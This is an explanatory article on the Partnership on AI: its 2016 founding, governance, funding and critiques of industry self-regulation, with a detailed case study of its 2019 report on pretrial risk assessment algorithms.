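# The Partnership on AI: an industry-founded body for governing artificial intelligence

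## What the Partnership on AI is and how it was founded

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit organisation in which technology companies, academics and civil society groups (nonprofits independent of companies and the state, such as human rights organisations) work out advice on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 under its full name, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. It typically publishes recommendations on good practice, which members are not required to follow. In July 2026 it said it had more than 150 member organisations, which it calls partners.

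Political scientists and diplomats would call the Partnership a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments help make recommendations or rules. Partners do not have to fund the Partnership or help run it. Companies pay membership dues, foundations give grants, and only some partners have a seat on the board. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

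### The announcement of September 2016

The companies sent mostly researchers to present the Partnership at the headquarters of IBM's Watson division in New York. Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind that decade's AI boom, ran AI research at Facebook. Francesca Rossi came from IBM, and Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, belonged to the founding group but was absent from the photograph. Horvitz and Suleyman became the first co-chairs. The Partnership named its first full board in January 2017, with Greg Corrado in the Google/DeepMind seat. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reproduces the statement.

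Accounts of the founding count five, six or seven founders. They differ partly because DeepMind had asked to take part separately from its parent company, and some lists count it as a separate founder. The rest of the difference comes from Apple, which had worked with the group since before the launch but formally joined as a founding member only four months after the launch.

In its founding press release, the Partnership on AI promised to conduct research, recommend best practices and publish its research under an open licence. Its subjects would include fairness, privacy, the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. The founding companies would provide money and research resources, and would share leadership with outsiders on a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported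 a further, much more demanding promise to make public the details of all the group's discussions and meetings.

The press release also stated that the new organisation "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". But Horvitz said at the time that research supported by the Partnership might help regulators find the specific contexts in which regulating AI would be appropriate, as reported in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). Eighteen months later the Partnership's first executive director, Terah Lyons, appeared before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, repeated that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation and added that it intended to be "a resource to policymakers". By 2026 the Partnership's standard description of itself included working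 closely with governments to inform public policy.

### Eight tenets and seven pillars

At the launch the companies also published eight principles, which members say they "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Shortened, Partnership on AI's *Tenets* commit members to:

1. seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible;
2. educate and listen to the public, and ask for its views on the Partnership's work;
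3. support open research and dialogue on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI;
4. hold that AI research must engage with, and be accountable to, a broad range of stakeholders;
5. include business representatives, so that the concerns of particular industries get a hearing;
6. maximise benefits and address challenges, by protecting privacy and security, respecting the interests of everyone whom AI may affect, keeping research communities socially responsible, making the technology robust and secure, and opposing uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights;
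7. hold that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate;
8. build a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

Most of these describe attitudes. A company could sincerely hold nearly all of them without changing a product, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that it had stopped "striving". The main exception is the clause on human rights, which refers to texts outside the Partnership, such as treaties, that an outsider could compare with a company's conduct. However, the tenets do not provide for such a comparison or set any consequence for a breach.

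Horvitz told Xconomy that he felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but as drafts went back and forth he sensed that some of the other companies were putting the wording through legal review to see what it might imply for business. He did not think anyone felt the final text was a compromise. This is the impression of one participant, who was also a co-chair, but it suggests that some companies read even these mild sentences as possible commitments.

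The pillars are the subjects on which the Partnership planned to work. Data & Society, a research institute that joined in May 2017, listed seven in its own announcement:

- "safety-critical AI";
- fairness, transparency and accountability;
- the ways in which people and AI systems can work together;
- the effects of AI on jobs and the economy;
- its wider influence on society, for instance on privacy and democracy;
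- uses of AI for the public good, such as in education and public health;
- "special initiatives".

The last of these was a catch-all category, and it soon dropped off the list. Lyons named six pillars in her 2018 testimony and said that the Partnership would also consider projects outside them. Three of the pillars got working groups at the start: labour, fairness and safety-critical AI. Each group had two chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit.

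The Partnership uses "safety-critical AI" to mean AI whose failure could cause serious harm, and also as the name of its programme on that subject. The term's meaning has shifted since 2017 and 2018, when the examples came from medicine and transport, such as a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour or a car that misreads a road. The large general-purpose models that now dominate discussions of AI safety did not yet exist.

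### Why competitors acted together

The founders said the project grew out of friendships and professional contacts. eWeek reported that research scientists at the five companies had been talking for about a year, and that in early 2016 they began to discuss a joint nonprofit. They said they worried that competition was speeding up the technology while work on its social effects lagged behind. Horvitz gave the example of a system trained on biased data, whose designers may not notice the problem until someone points to a bad decision.

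Critics said the companies expected regulation and wanted to pre-empt it. On 1 September 2016, four weeks before the launch, The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reported that a main concern in the industry was that regulators might "jump in" with rules, and that the companies were therefore designing a "self-policing organization". This is usually called self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and applies them without legal compulsion. The harsher charge is ethics washing, in which a company uses talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding rules.

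Neither account has much independent evidence. The first relies on statements by the Partnership's founders. Several people gave the second in 2016, but much of it traces back to one newspaper article, John Markoff's story in the Times. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* repeated the suggestion that the companies wanted to head off government regulation, and attributed it to an inference by Markoff. mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), an angry blog post, responded to the same story. Markoff's sentence about regulators has no named source. The people he quoted by name were more guarded. David Kenny, who ran Watson at IBM, accepted "a role for government" and complained that policy often lags technology.

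Some circumstantial evidence still supports the critics. Horvitz funded a Stanford University project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose first report came out on the day of Markoff's article. The report's panel concluded that attempts to regulate AI "in general" would be misguided, since AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one field to another. People can honestly hold that view as an argument for regulating medical AI as medicine and cars as cars, but it would also suit a company that preferred no general AI law.

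A third motive is easier to document because a founder, Herbrich, said in his launch statement that the Partnership would "improve customer trust". Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought it aimed at least partly to calm public fears about AI, some of which, such as the fear of losing jobs, he considered reasonable.

These motives are compatible, since researchers may start a conversation for their own reasons and their employers may agree to fund it for others. The objection on mathbabe was that insiders whom the public could not identify were deciding in private what counts as benefit and harm, and to whom. That objection would stand whatever the motive was. The founders responded by bringing in outsiders, and The New York Times reported that they had in mind the precedent of the Global Network Initiative, in which companies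 and nongovernmental organisations work together on free expression and privacy.

Many academics welcomed the plan. The Partnership collected endorsements from Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher in Montreal, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, among others. Its *About Us* page still displayed them in 2021. Some academics hoped for research money. Hager pointed out in *World’s Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* that industry supplied only about 10% of the funding for computing research, and saw the Partnership as a possible source of more.

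### Members and leaders since 2016

- **January 2017.** Apple joins, and the Partnership names a board of six corporate and six independent members with equal votes. One of the independents is Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of the AI company Anthropic.
- **May 2017.** The Partnership on AI admits 22 organisations, 8 of them companies (including Intel, Sony and Salesforce) and 14 nonprofits (including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation).
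- **October 2017.** Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser on technology policy, becomes the first executive director. The Partnership on AI adds 21 partners to its existing 32, among them Amnesty International and the chip maker NVIDIA.
- **October 2018.** The Chinese search company Baidu joins. The Partnership on AI introduces it as "Our First Chinese Member"; it later leaves.
- **January 2021.** Lyons steps down, and Rebecca Finlay, a member of the board, takes over as acting executive director, as Lyons and Horvitz, in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, announced.
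- **October 2021.** Finlay becomes chief executive.
- **July 2026.** The Partnership reports more than 150 partners.

Finlay was still chief executive on 29 September 2026, when GZERO Media published an interview with her, *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026).

Membership grew fastest at the beginning, from a handful of founders to 53 partners in thirteen months. By September 2019 there were 89 partners in 13 countries, according to Wired UK's *A global group is building a masterplan to make AI fair* (2019). Growth has been slower since, with 13 new partners in 2025. Some partners have also left, the best known being the digital-rights group Access Now in 2020.

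An organization's status as a company or nonprofit can also change. In 2017 the Partnership counted OpenAI among its nonprofit partners, so Amodei sat on the independent side of the board. OpenAI has since become one of the world's largest commercial AI developers. Anyone who judges the early Partnership's balance by counting board seats has to decide how to classify Amodei's.

Membership figures also show little about how much influence members have. In *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, Roman (2017) wondered how much sway the first large group of nonprofits to join would have, especially on issues where good practice might conflict with the companies' business interests.

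### Can such a body do what a state does?

The Partnership publishes recommendations, and each partner decides whether to apply them. Even "self-regulation" overstates its authority, because neither the launch announcement nor the tenets gave it a state's powers to bind companies without their consent, demand documents, send inspectors, impose fines or take products off the market. A partner that dislikes a recommendation can also resign.

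A voluntary body may still achieve some of what a law would, and sooner, if companies follow its advice because competitors do or because their own engineers find it useful. Whether this has happened depends on uptake, which here means a documented change in what a company does that results from a recommendation. A company that signs a framework or praises it in a press release has only endorsed it, and may not have changed what it does. Uptake is hard to prove, since a company that changes its practice may be responding to a new law, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

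Finlay herself said in July 2026 that the field of responsible AI has plenty of principles and that "what it lacks is proof". She was announcing a Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will record what they have done to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report that will assess those records. The site will open to the public in the spring of 2027. Her remark concerned the whole field, but the Partnership had been publishing recommendations in that field for years, and it would have had less need of the project if it had extensive records of organisations adopting them.

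In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new self-regulatory body for AI (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, and is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. The new body's oversight of its members would go well beyond anything the 2016 announcement proposed. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) pointed to a different precedent, crediting the safety of air travel to governments, which in 1944 set up a common international agency to replace a patchwork of national rules.

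## Who pays, who sits on the board and who decides

The Partnership's rules keep its directors out of individual projects, so a company that dislikes a draft recommendation cannot have its director vote it down. It is harder to tell whether companies have other ways of getting what they want.

### The rules

The main public account of the rules is the Partnership on AI's own summary, *Transparency and Governance*. The Partnership offers its bylaws, a separate document, to anyone who makes a reasonable request, according to its *Form 990* for 2024, the return that larger US charities file each year with the tax authorities.

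The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from nonprofits. The six nonprofit directors on the first board came from civil society, universities and philanthropy. Google and DeepMind share one of the company seats, alternating each year. This stops Google from holding two votes through a company it owns.

The board looks after the finances and approves the overall framework for research and strategy, but directors do not decide the substance or outcome of particular projects. The Partnership says this is so that it can publish recommendations even when they would hurt the founding companies' profits. For example, the board could decide that the Partnership will work on jobs and automation, but it would have no say over the conclusions of a report on the subject.

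Any organisation can apply to become a partner at any time, but it needs the board's approval to join. The company directors therefore have a say in which critics are admitted. They do not seem to have used it to exclude critics in the early years, when the board admitted Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Each member company makes an annual contribution, the membership dues mentioned in Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Partnership treats these payments as gifts towards its general running costs, so a company cannot use them to pay for a report on a subject it likes.

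This last rule covers only "primary corporate funding", and it is unclear from the summary whether a company may give additional money for a specific project. The rule also leaves out foundations. At the end of 2020, donors had restricted the use of $1.3 million of the Partnership's $12.0 million in net assets, according to Partnership on AI's *Form 990* for 2020. If company money is never earmarked, these restrictions must have come mostly from foundations, which would then have had more formal control over how the Partnership used their money than the companies had.

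The Partnership also has a conflict-of-interest policy. A director with a financial interest in a proposed transaction, such as the Partnership buying services from the director's firm, has to disclose it and leave the room during the discussion and vote. As the return describes it, the policy does not clearly apply to a director who votes on a research strategy that might embarrass his or her employer, a conflict that company directors would face rather often.

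### The board

In its return for 2024, the Partnership listed 18 directors besides Finlay, its chief executive: Jatin Aythora, Esha Bhandari, Ben Coppin, William Covington, Natasha Crampton, Jerremy Holland, Angela Kane, Vukosi Marivate, Lori McGlinchey, Lama Nachman, Prem Natarajan, Joelle Pineau, Rohit Prasad, Francesca Rossi, Brittany Smith, Martin Tisné, Nicol Turner Lee and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Only Rossi, who represented IBM at the launch, and Holland also appear on the return for 2017. Horvitz, who chaired the board from the beginning, was still chair in 2023 but is not on the 2024 list.

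The return does not list the directors' employers, so it can't be used to check whether the 18 split into nine and nine. It does give a number of "independent" directors, but this is a tax term that mostly concerns whether a director is paid by the charity or does business with it. The number therefore doesn't measure independence from the industry. In 2020 the Partnership counted all ten of its voting directors as independent, although Horvitz of Microsoft and Rossi of IBM were on the board that year.

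The Partnership reported 19 voting members for 2024, so Finlay presumably has a vote. If the other 18 are divided equally between company and nonprofit directors, and a simple majority decides, she would settle any vote in which the two halves opposed each other. She is not a neutral outsider, since the board approves her salary, but neither half could get its way without her or someone from the other side. If she had no vote, either half could block any proposal by sticking together. The public summary does not include the voting rules, so this is only a guess. Directors probably seldom vote in two solid blocs, since the companies compete with each other and the nonprofits disagree on many issues.

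It is also unclear whether the board has always been balanced. The 2018 return lists nine directors, who could not have been split equally between the two sides. Three directors from the 2017 return, including Amodei, are no longer listed. The simplest explanation is that some seats were vacant for a while. That would be little evidence of the Partnership's intentions, but a vacancy on one side still changes the balance while it lasts.

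### The money

The news organisation ProPublica republishes the main figures from the returns in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Rounded, and in millions of dollars, they are:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
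| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

The first grants from the six founding companies covered several years, which probably explains much of the early surplus. The Partnership then spent more than it took in for five years in a row. These deficits totaled $7.3 million and used up a little over half of the reserve. At the end of 2024, the remaining net assets equaled about ten months of spending.

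Contributions made up 93% of revenue in 2024, and most of the rest was rent. Form 990 does not separate companies' gifts from foundations' gifts, so the returns do not show how the balance between them has changed since 2018. The annual report for 2025 does separate them, with slightly more than half coming from companies.

According to its tax returns, the Partnership received $7.29 million in contributions in 2020, of which 14 donors gave $7.05 million, or about 97%. The largest donor gave $1.1 million. Seven gave $400,000 each, which looks like a standard fee for some class of partner, but this is speculation because the public copy omits the donors' names.

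The Partnership's 2024 tax return suggests that its funding remained concentrated. To test whether a charity has broad support, US tax law excludes from public support anything a donor gives beyond 2% of the charity's total support over five years. For the Partnership, the limit for 2020 to 2024 was about $700,000 per donor. Of the $33.3 million it received in contributions, $15.0 million was above the limit. The donors who exceeded it gave more than $15.0 million in total, because that figure excludes the first $700,000 from each. The Partnership still passed the test, with 52% of its support counting as public against a minimum of one third.

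These sums are small for the founders. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in January 2025 that the company expected to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in the fiscal year ending that June. That is $9.1 million an hour, so the Partnership's entire revenue for 2024 would have paid for roughly one hour of that spending. A founder could double or stop its contribution without a visible change in its own accounts.

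### Lyons's case that companies had no veto

Lyons gave the most detailed defence of the arrangement in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat, when she was executive director. When the interviewer asked about ethics washing, she accepted that people might see an organisation like hers as "a fig leaf for industry", but said they should look at its work. She said that companies held a lot of power in the world at large, but that the Partnership equalised that power when it brought people together, and that companies "can't veto our work" because it might make them look bad.

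The written rules support Lyons's narrower claim, since they bar any director from deciding the outcome of a project. It is much harder to check whether power was equal in practice. Lyons was running the organisation and had good reason to think well of it, while researchers at MIT claimed that the nonprofits had no power.

The Partnership's published work up to then did little to test the veto claim either. Its most forceful publication called for courts to stop using risk-assessment software in bail decisions, which would have required little change from the founding companies. A better test would be a recommendation that cost a founder money and that the Partnership published despite that founder's objections. The rules and tax returns don't show whether this has happened.

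Lyons also expected companies to follow the recommendations because they would feel compelled to adopt standards they had helped to set. This is plausible, but if companies comply because they took part in the drafting, the staff need them to keep taking part and to be reasonably happy with the result. That may give a company enough influence that it doesn't need a veto.

### Contributions that companies can stop

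The rule against earmarking prevents a company from attaching conditions to its money, but the company can still decline to renew its funding without giving a reason. That possibility might influence the staff even if the company never threatens it, because they know their salaries depend on such funding.

The pressure this creates depends on how many companies would leave together. In 2020, losing one of the $400,000 donors would have cost the Partnership the equivalent of about 5% of its spending, a manageable loss. Losing all the corporate money would remove more than half of revenue at the 2025 share, and the reserve would not last long. The Partnership can therefore fairly safely anger one company, but it would be in trouble if it offended most of them, for example by supporting a strict law that the whole industry opposes.

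The foundations are probably the best reason to doubt that companies can dictate terms. They can also withdraw their funding, and some would presumably object if the organisation softened its work to please the industry. I know of no public evidence that a company has threatened to withhold its contribution over a recommendation, but such threats would normally be private, so this is weak reassurance.

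### The choice of topics

The board approves the research framework. Company directors hold half the seats, and no rule requires them to recuse themselves from this decision. They could therefore keep a project from starting, which would leave companies no need to influence its conclusions.

The clearest example is the power of the companies themselves. According to a 2020 statement, the Partnership had done no work on AI and the concentration of corporate power. In its return for 2024, the Partnership listed five main areas, none of which was about corporate power: labour and the economy, media integrity, fairness and transparency, safety-critical AI, and ABOUT ML, a project on how developers should document machine-learning systems. Some of this work, especially on labour, may touch on the subject in passing.

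This does not show that company directors blocked the subject. Lyons told VentureBeat that the staff chose projects by asking where the Partnership could contribute what no other institution could. Her example was a working group on AI-generated media, which had brought social media platforms together with news organisations such as the BBC and The New York Times. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but it favours subjects on which companies are willing to cooperate, because the Partnership's advantage over other institutions is its access to those companies. Companies are unlikely to welcome a study of whether they have become too powerful, and an academic or a regulator could do that study without them. Competition law may also have made it awkward for rival companies to discuss their market power in private.

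The gap could therefore have appeared without anyone objecting, though the effect on what the Partnership criticises is much the same as if someone had. Even when the Partnership takes up a contentious subject, it may not make a recommendation. It decided, for example, to take no position on facial recognition.

### Unequal staff time

Equal votes on the board don't give members equal capacity to help draft recommendations. Drafting one takes months of calls, comments and meetings. A large technology company can assign a policy team to this work, while a human rights group may have one person who covers AI along with several other subjects.

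Lyons said that civil society groups were under-resourced and that the Partnership could not expect them to turn up "without appropriate compensation and financial support". The staff called their response "capacity building", which included payments to nonprofits.

The Partnership's return for 2020 shows $223,000 in grants, more than half of which went to a research fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University. The payment that best fits Lyons's description is a $20,000 honorarium to First Draft News, a nonprofit that worked on misinformation, for taking part. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, and the American Psychological Association each received $12,500 in connection with co-chair roles. These three payments total $45,000, or about 0.5% of the year's expenses. The return lists only recipients of more than $5,000, so there may have been smaller payments.

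For comparison, the Partnership paid one of its own research scientists $158,000 in 2020. At that rate, $20,000 buys between six and seven weeks of work. That could easily make the difference in whether a small nonprofit can send someone to a series of meetings. It would not pay for a person to follow every draft for a year, which a company can afford to do on several subjects at once.

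## How a recommendation was drafted: the 2019 report on algorithms in pretrial detention

In April 2019 the Partnership published a report on software that many American courts use to help decide who should stay in jail before trial. VentureBeat called it the Partnership's first research report. Outsiders know more than usual about the drafting because a researcher at a member organisation later quoted internal emails from the time.

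### What the tools do and what S.B. 10 required

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Its developers use records of past defendants to measure how features such as criminal history or questionnaire answers relate to these outcomes. A court officer enters the same kinds of information about a new defendant, and the tool converts it into a score, often a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "medium risk". Most of these models are much simpler than modern neural networks.

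Supporters hoped the tools would replace cash bail, under which defendants who cannot pay stay in jail even if they are not dangerous. California chose this route in Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which the governor signed on 28 August 2018. The law would have abolished cash bail from October 2019. The state's courts get their rules from the Judicial Council, which described the new system in a consultation paper, Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018). Police would release most people arrested for minor offences within 12 hours, without an assessment. A new service at each court would assess almost everyone else and sort them into three groups, mainly by their score:

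- **Low risk:** the service would have to release them before their first court hearing, the arraignment, with some exceptions.
- **Medium risk:** the service could release or hold them, under rules that each court would write.
- **High risk:** they would stay in jail until the arraignment, when a judge would consider their case.

After the arraignment, a judge could keep someone in jail only if the prosecutor asked for it and there was clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. A high score could therefore keep a person in jail for a while before any judge looked at the case. The score would also matter later, because under the council's draft rules judges had to give it "significant weight".

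### From a draft statement to a report

Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, described the drafting in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked its academic members, which included the Media Lab, to contribute to a collective statement to the Judicial Council about S.B. 10, writing, "We believe there is room to impact this legislation". The statement was probably meant for the council's consultation, which closed on 14 December. The draft does not seem to be public, and it is unclear whether the Partnership sent it.

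In December, Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether, including technical adjustments meant to make the tools fair. One colleague wrote that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment, because it presented the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. Another called the draft weak and worried that it would help legitimise industry-led regulation. They urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave the Partnership. Ochigame wanted him to leave publicly and form a rival alliance, and a colleague suggested giving the money to groups that did more substantial work on criminal justice. Ito acknowledged the problem, but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

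Other groups wrote to the council themselves. Human Rights Watch (2018), a partner, had opposed S.B. 10 because it required the tools and gave judges too much unchecked discretion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also a partner, asked for meaningful restrictions on how courts used the tools. In *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), the research group Upturn and six other organisations asked the council to change the rules substantially. They argued that a tool can show only that a defendant resembles people in a riskier group, not whether that particular person has to be in jail.

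In January 2019 a referendum on S.B. 10 qualified for the 2020 ballot, which put the law on hold. That made the council's rules much less urgent, which may be one reason the Partnership turned its work on California into a report on the whole United States. Between 30 and 40 partner organisations suggested changes to the report or wrote parts of it, and the Partnership published it on 26 April 2019.

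According to Ochigame, the staff responded to the criticism by adding a sentence to the final version stating that "many experts" believe nobody can justly be detained on the basis of a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), contains almost the same sentence. Ochigame considered the added sentence a "meek concession". Many civil society groups had already taken this position in public, so the staff were reporting their view without adopting it.

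### The ten requirements

The central part of Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* is a list of minimum requirements for anyone who builds or uses such a tool. In shortened form, they are:

1. The training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict.
2. Developers must measure bias in the model and reduce it.
3. A tool must not merge different predictions, such as missing a court date and being arrested again, into one score.
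4. Users must be able to understand the predictions and how the tool makes them.
5. The tool should show how uncertain each prediction is.
6. Judges, lawyers and court staff must attend training on the tool's limits.
7. Policymakers must make the policy choices, such as how high a risk justifies detention.
8. Outside researchers must be able to examine the design and the training data, so governments must not use tools whose makers keep them secret.
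9. Courts must keep records that let a defendant check and challenge a score.
10. States and counties must monitor the tools they use and publish independent audits.

A court could meet some of these requirements fairly quickly, for example by training its judges. The first is much harder, because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes. Developers use arrests instead, and arrests partly reflect where police go and whom they stop. Police arrest black Americans for possessing marijuana much more often than white Americans, although the two groups use it at similar rates. A model trained on these arrests will overestimate the difference in behaviour. To correct this, a developer would have to adjust the data using another source, such as surveys of crime victims, and find a way to check that the adjustment had worked. The Partnership knew of no tool whose developers had done this.

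The second requirement runs into a mathematical problem. Suppose that a tool labels people high or low risk, and that in every racial group police later arrest 60% of the people with the high label and 20% of those with the low label. The labels then mean the same thing for everyone, which statisticians call calibration within groups. Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
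|---|---|---|
| People whom the tool labels high risk | 500 | 250 |
| People whom police later arrest | 400 | 300 |
| People whom police do not arrest | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, people whom the tool had labelled high risk | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

Among people who would not have been arrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group B. The tool treats the scores consistently, and the gap appears only because the groups have different arrest rates. A developer could close the gap, but the labels would then mean different things in the two groups. The Partnership accepted that a tool using criminal justice data generally cannot both close the gap and keep the labels' meaning the same, and suggested avoiding tools that do extremely badly on either measure. Telling developers to remove bias is therefore not enough, because someone first has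 to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

The fourth requirement is about more ordinary misunderstandings. A judge who sees a score of 5 out of 5 may assume that the defendant will almost certainly flee or commit a crime. Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues, whose study the Partnership cited, found that only 35% of the people in the top category of one risk assessment tool missed court or were arrested again before trial.

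The Partnership did not believe that any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. It said policymakers could either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until someone showed that the problems had been solved, or try to improve the tools and write detailed standards for them. It did not choose between these options, but it added that courts should compare the tools not only with cash bail but also with other reforms, such as reminding defendants of their court dates, which makes them more likely to turn up.

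The Partnership was firmer about detention without a hearing. It thought that using the tools to release more people automatically might be reasonable, but that courts should not use them to detain anyone automatically without a timely individual hearing. This seems to count against S.B. 10, under which a high-risk label would have kept people in jail until arraignment. But the Partnership did not say how soon the hearing had to be, so a defender of the law could have argued that arraignment was soon enough.

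### Whose views the report contains

The Partnership wrote that nobody should read the report as the view of any specific member. It described the text as an attempt to report views that were widely held among AI researchers. Within the text, it attributed different claims to different groups:

| Claim | Whom the Partnership credited with it |
|---|---|
| Current tools are not ready to help decide whom to detain without an individual hearing | "An overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted |
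| No improvement could make it just to detain someone on a score without such a hearing | "Many experts", in the press release; the report notes that members had no consensus |
| Nobody could realistically collect enough good data | "Some of the experts within the Partnership" |
| Governments might set standards that are easy to meet | "Many of our members" |
| Policymakers need to set standards | The Partnership itself |

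The Partnership called for standards in its own name, but attributed the more radical claims to some of its experts or members. Readers cannot tell how many partners favoured a ban, because "many" could mean ten organisations or thirty people. When the Partnership replied to a request from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, it described a "consensus view of our Partners" that nobody should use current tools to automate pretrial detention. The report had made a weaker statement, attributing a similar claim to most of the experts consulted.

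Few contributors spoke publicly. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed directly. According to Quartz's *Major tech companies want to remain anonymous while criticizing the automation of criminal justice*, Microsoft was the only large technology company to give any support under its own name. The Microsoft researcher quoted in the press release said only that guidelines for algorithmic decisions were increasingly important. Logan Koepke of Upturn said that, to Upturn's knowledge, no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the report's requirements.

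This anonymity probably made the report easier to finish, because a company that disagreed with a paragraph could let it through without being held to it. But for the same reason, the report is not evidence that a given company, such as Amazon or Google, accepted any particular claim in it.

### Ochigame's account and the published text

Ochigame's account includes private messages from Ito. In December 2018 David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, suggested to Ito that search and social media companies should set up a body to regulate themselves. Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups. He wrote of the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that seemed to work badly, such as risk scores for bail. Ochigame also reports that in January 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed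 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", although both claimed to have started with better intentions.

This account comes from a participant, Ochigame, who had volunteered with Critical Resistance, one of the groups campaigning against the tools, and says so in the article. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment. The emails are good evidence of what the Media Lab's researchers thought at the time, but much weaker evidence of what was in the draft, because readers see only a few quotations from it, chosen by a critic.

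Ito's complaint may also be weaker evidence than it seems. His own researchers had been telling him that the draft was weak, so he may have been passing on their judgement rather than his own. He wrote about four months before the report came out, so he cannot have been describing the final text.

Much of the press thought that text was severe. Quartz reported that the Partnership had recommended that governments stop using the tools. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms* (2019) described it as saying that algorithms should not decide whether to jail people. Vanian's *Law Enforcement Shouldn't Rely Entirely on A.I. to Decide Whether to Detain Suspects* (2019) gave a milder reading, that AI could be useful but had significant limits. Passages in the report support both readings. VentureBeat was the most exact, reporting that policymakers should either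 avoid the tools or meet the requirements.

Most of what Ochigame says is compatible with the published report. The draft may have been weak in December and much stronger by April, after objections from the Media Lab and possibly others. The Media Lab researchers also wanted the Partnership to reject the technology in principle, and it may have refused to do so while still condemning every tool then in use. The researchers thought that a list of conditions implied that someone could eventually meet them, and the final report doesn't rule that out.

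I think Ochigame undersells the final version, though. The article mentions the sentence about individual hearings as the staff's response to criticism, but leaves out that the Partnership presented ending the use of the tools in detention decisions as one of two options, and that it quoted Human Rights Watch's alternative to the tools at length. Without the draft, outsiders can't tell whether these passages were already there or the staff added them because of the objections.

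Ochigame's account does not show that companies weakened the text either. It describes no company asking for a change, and Ochigame points out that none of the large firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, although several sold facial recognition. If Ochigame's wider charge of ethics washing is right, a company might still have disliked the precedent a ban would set.

### Why agreement produced a list of conditions

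VentureBeat described two camps among the members. Some thought it impossible to use algorithms fairly in criminal justice, because nobody could remove the historical bias from the data. Others thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges. The camps could not have agreed on a ban or on continued use, but both could accept that no court should use a tool until it met ten demanding requirements. Members who wanted a ban could expect that no tool would ever qualify, while those who liked the idea of the tools could expect that a better one eventually would.

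Peter Eckersley, who helped to convene the group, described more or less this outcome in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, a short note on his website about the report of the same name. He wrote that the group had agreed on what such systems would need to do to become appropriate, but not on whether they ever could be. This explanation requires only that the staff wanted one text and that the members disagreed, not that anyone acted in bad faith or that any company used its money as a threat.

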